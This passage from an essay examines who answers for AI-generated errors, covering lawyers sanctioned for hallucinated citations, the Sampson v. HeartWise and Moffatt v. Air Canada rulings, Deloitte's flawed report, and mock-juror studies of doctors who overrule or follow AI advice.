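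Later decisions and guidance usually cite *Mata*, though it wasn't quite the first such case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who maintains a public database of these cases, lists one from April 2023 in which a Brazilian court fined a lawyer over a submission he had co-written with ChatGPT.

The database had 129 cases from 12 countries in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day between May and October, though some may have been older decisions he had only just found.

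The database normally includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. Most cases involve fake citations, but some involve made-up quotations or exhibits, and in a few, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Fakes that nobody noticed are left out. The database includes people who represent themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how many lawyers have broken their professional duties. In Canada, 81% of the decisions in a similar database involve people who represented themselves, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

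### Remorse and the size of the penalty

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons in a worse case than *Mata*. Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of a client sentenced to life in prison. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including a description of the gunman's clothes.

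The court fined Aarons $5,000, the same amount as in *Mata*, where the client stood to lose an injury claim. It also held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. It found that he lacked remorse and concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could invent facts. His client now has a public defender, and the appeal was still pending when the court imposed the fine.

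A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached the rules of professional conduct over a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer who files documents in a court for colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

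The local counsel's position was much like the junior doctor's, since he signed other people's work with little time to check it. The Delaware judge still found that he had breached his duty, but apparently took the circumstances into account when deciding the penalty. A medical board could treat the junior doctor the same way. That would be fairer than excusing her or punishing her as if she had had plenty of time, but it wouldn't give the next doctor more time to check.

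Courts seem to care a great deal about how lawyers respond when their errors are discovered. The lawyers in *Mata* defended their fake citations, and the New Mexico court criticised Aarons's attitude. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in an unapologetic lawyer's filings, then fined the lawyer and referred them to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. This fits Bovens's account of accountability, in which the duty to explain oneself matters as much as the penalty. Judging lawyers by their response also rewards those who apologise well, whether or not they check their next brief.

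Hallucinated citations can hurt the client whether the lawyer wins or loses. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who file them sometimes still win because they were right about the underlying dispute, though their credibility is "in tatters". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who granted part of a lawyer's motion but fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Another judge, Linda Kevins of New York, said that fake cases waste the opposing side's time and money and may damage the reputation of the judges named in them.

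### Whether penalties have reduced the errors

Penalties have grown, at least in Canada. In June 2026 a tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended Ontario lawyer representing himself, to pay C$31,150 in costs to his regulator after he cited some cases that didn't exist and others irrelevant to his argument. The previous Canadian record was C$17,550. A Toronto lawyer also faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading a court about AI use.

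The number of cases has grown as well. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who runs the Canadian database, counted seven decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in roughly the first half of 2026. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 150. Zheng expects the problem to get worse even if penalties increase.

These figures don't prove that penalties are useless, because many more people now use AI to write legal documents and judges have learned to look for fakes. People without lawyers, who have no licence to lose, account for most of the Canadian decisions. A better measure would be the yearly share of lawyers' filings that contain an invented case. If that share fell while use of AI grew, penalties might be working even as the total rose.

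Fines alone may do little to make lawyers check their briefs. If a lawyer believes that one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case and that courts notice half of them, she would expect a $5,000 fine to cost her an average of $50 per unchecked brief, while an hour of checking might cost $300. The possible loss of her licence or her clients is a much stronger reason to check, but it influences only lawyers who know they are taking a risk. Aarons said he didn't know, though the judges found this hard to believe.

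The errors are also becoming harder to notice. Zheng says older models often gave fake cases generic names or left out the year, whereas newer ones produce realistic citations. Newer models also cite real cases that are irrelevant, and one Canadian lawyer filed a document with fake quotations attributed to real cases. As with references in scholarly papers, the number of invented sources could fall while the number of misleading ones rises.

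Courts could catch invented cases earlier by running an automated reference checker on every filing before a judge reads it. Charlotin has developed one, which he offers to demonstrate to potential users. Such checks would protect clients and opponents whether or not lawyers feared a fine. Somebody would still have to read the real cases to see whether they supported the argument.

Doctors have faced far fewer proceedings over AI than lawyers, judging by the fourteen complaints to the General Medical Council. This doesn't mean they make fewer mistakes with it, because a family doctor has much less reason to look for errors than a legal opponent does.

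### The Alabama heart-screening case

In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court issued one of the few rulings on software and a patient's death. Bettelheim writes that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The opinion, reproduced on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is less favourable to the developer than this account suggests.

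Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in August 2015 for a heart check. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, where employees entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" using preset protocols. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. It listed his heart ultrasound as normal, although one of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died.

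A nurse practitioner at the clinic told him in effect that he was healthy. Less than three weeks later he collapsed and died of an irregular heartbeat caused by an inherited disease of the heart muscle. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and a lower court dismissed all her claims before trial.

The Supreme Court agreed that the widow's negligence claim against HeartWise had to fail, partly because of the licence. Under it, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise supplied the software, entered the data and returned the report. The widow accused HeartWise of misreading tests and failing to refer her husband to a specialist, which were the doctors' jobs. She had not alleged that it entered the data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either. Her own expert, a cardiologist, blamed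 the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people in their fifties. The widow had also conceded that the state's malpractice law, which governs claims about medical care, did not apply to HeartWise.

But the court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise. The company had promised in its advertising to find hidden heart problems, and the judges thought a fair-minded person could conclude that its website helped persuade Sampson to go. They did not decide whether the advertising was false or caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the lower court. They also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, who had never asked for those claims to be dismissed. The judges sent much of the case back to the lower court without deciding who was to blame.

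The ruling suggests that a licence can protect the vendor of software that drafts discharge letters from a claim that the vendor should have read the patient's chart. The licence may give much less protection against a claim that the software regularly leaves out allergies. To bring that claim, the woman in intensive care would need evidence about many letters besides her own, and only the hospital or vendor is likely to have that evidence. A fraud claim probably wouldn't help her, since she never saw the vendor's advertising.

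Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what the AI they design, train and deploy does. The Alabama case only partly supports his view, because the surviving claim against the developer was about its promises, not its software's performance.

### An airline and a consulting firm

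A company that uses an AI tool can less easily deny responsibility when no professional comes between the tool and the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

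Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

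The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a prominent warning might have changed the result, because the tribunal asked whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. In the Alabama case, HeartWise could point to the doctors who were supposed to interpret its reports, while Air Canada could point only to its chatbot. Putting a professional between the tool and the public may protect the patient, but it also gives the developer someone else to blame, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

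A client may instead hold a consulting firm to account through their contract. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian branch wrote a report for the country's employment department, for a fee of about A$440,000. The report was about a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

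The repayment was quicker than a lawsuit, and the firm answered for the work without leaving one junior consultant to take the blame. But the money went to the department, which had published the report without noticing the errors. Welfare recipients, who had the most to lose from a bad report, were not parties to the contract.

### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who overrules AI

Few courts have ruled on how AI changes a doctor's liability, and most malpractice cases settle or take years to reach a verdict. Researchers have therefore presented invented cases to members of the public. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University, who published the first in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

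More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, which led to permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions:

1. The radiologist worked without AI.
2. The AI also missed the abnormality.
3. The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it was wrong when it called a scan normal.
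4. The AI flagged the abnormality, and the radiologist disagreed.
5. The AI flagged it, the radiologist disagreed, and participants learned how often the AI's flags were wrong.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed than when it had not. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in every version of a case. In the brain case, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and just over 56% when the radiologist worked without AI. In the cancer case, the figure was 78.7% when the AI had flagged the tumour.

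Participants judged the radiologist more leniently when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often such misses happened. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who knew the error rate were also more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with a correct flag. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If they learn that many of its flags are false alarms, they can see that a good radiologist has to overrule it regularly.

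Part of the penalty for overruling the AI seems reasonable, however, because a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again. The experiment had no version in which a human colleague gave the same warning, so it can't show that jurors trust machines more than people. The participants also read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The results may still affect real cases, because lawyers decide whether to settle partly by guessing what a jury would do.

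### Reading the scan twice

A later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times.

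When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she had read it twice, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. Given the sample sizes, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points. Most participants still sided against the radiologist who read twice. But her result was close to that of the radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame that came with using AI.

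The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of judging before seeing the AI's answer. The junior doctor's one-minute list of what the letter must contain might be enough if jurors are impressed by her judging first, but if they want two full readings, she will need much more time. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes radiologists longer but should reduce their liability when they miss something.

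The second reading reduced blame without helping this patient, which is also a little worrying. Jurors may reasonably take the second reading as evidence of care. But a hospital could adopt the procedure mainly as legal protection, and hurried doctors could do a cursory first reading just to have it on record.

### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

Radiologists look for something that is either there or not, but when doctors choose a treatment, the AI may recommend something that most doctors wouldn't do. Legal scholars had feared that jurors would punish doctors for following such unusual advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United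 States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The mean ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

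| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. The doctor who gave a non-standard dose on the AI's advice was rated slightly better than the one who gave the standard dose against it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The AI's recommendation therefore gave the doctor some protection, even when the dose was non-standard.

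The 248 German physicians in the study also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). Medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect, although these physicians came from only four academic hospitals. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants under preset rules, for reasons such as failing attention checks.

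These results suggest that disagreeing with AI puts doctors at legal risk in fewer situations than the radiology experiments imply. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard treatment doesn't seem to face more liability than one who follows the advice. Rejecting the AI's advice is riskiest when it matches what other doctors would have done, or when it turns out to have been right.

### The bind for the professional

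Medical regulators expect doctors to overrule a model when it is wrong, but jurors may treat a doctor who overrules a correct model more harshly than if she had never used AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants her to write down her reasons for overruling it, and that note would also give the patient's lawyer proof that she saw the model's warning and dismissed it.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The American Medical Association has proposed moving liability to developers and hospitals, partly in response to this shift.

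The bind could make doctors too willing to agree with AI. Suppose an AI flags 60 brain scans, of which 20 show a bleed and 40 are false alarms. A radiologist dismisses 39 of the flags and is right about 38 of them. She has spared 38 patients further tests, but a jury will hear only about the patient whose bleed she missed. Legally, her safest course would be to order a follow-up for all 60. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

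Lawyers mostly don't have this problem. No court has a reason to punish a lawyer for refusing to cite a case she couldn't find. She can also usually find out whether the case exists by looking it up, whereas a radiologist who looks at a scan again may be just as uncertain as before.

The junior doctor could end up in either position. If a program warns her that the draft letter omits an allergy to amoxicillin, she can check the nurse's note in the chart, much as a lawyer looks up a case. But if the last twenty warnings were all duplicates or entries someone had already corrected, she may dismiss the next one without looking. A jury would probably judge her more harshly than if the hospital had never installed the program. Evidence that most of its warnings were false alarms could help her defence, but she can't produce it unless the hospital or the vendor has kept count.
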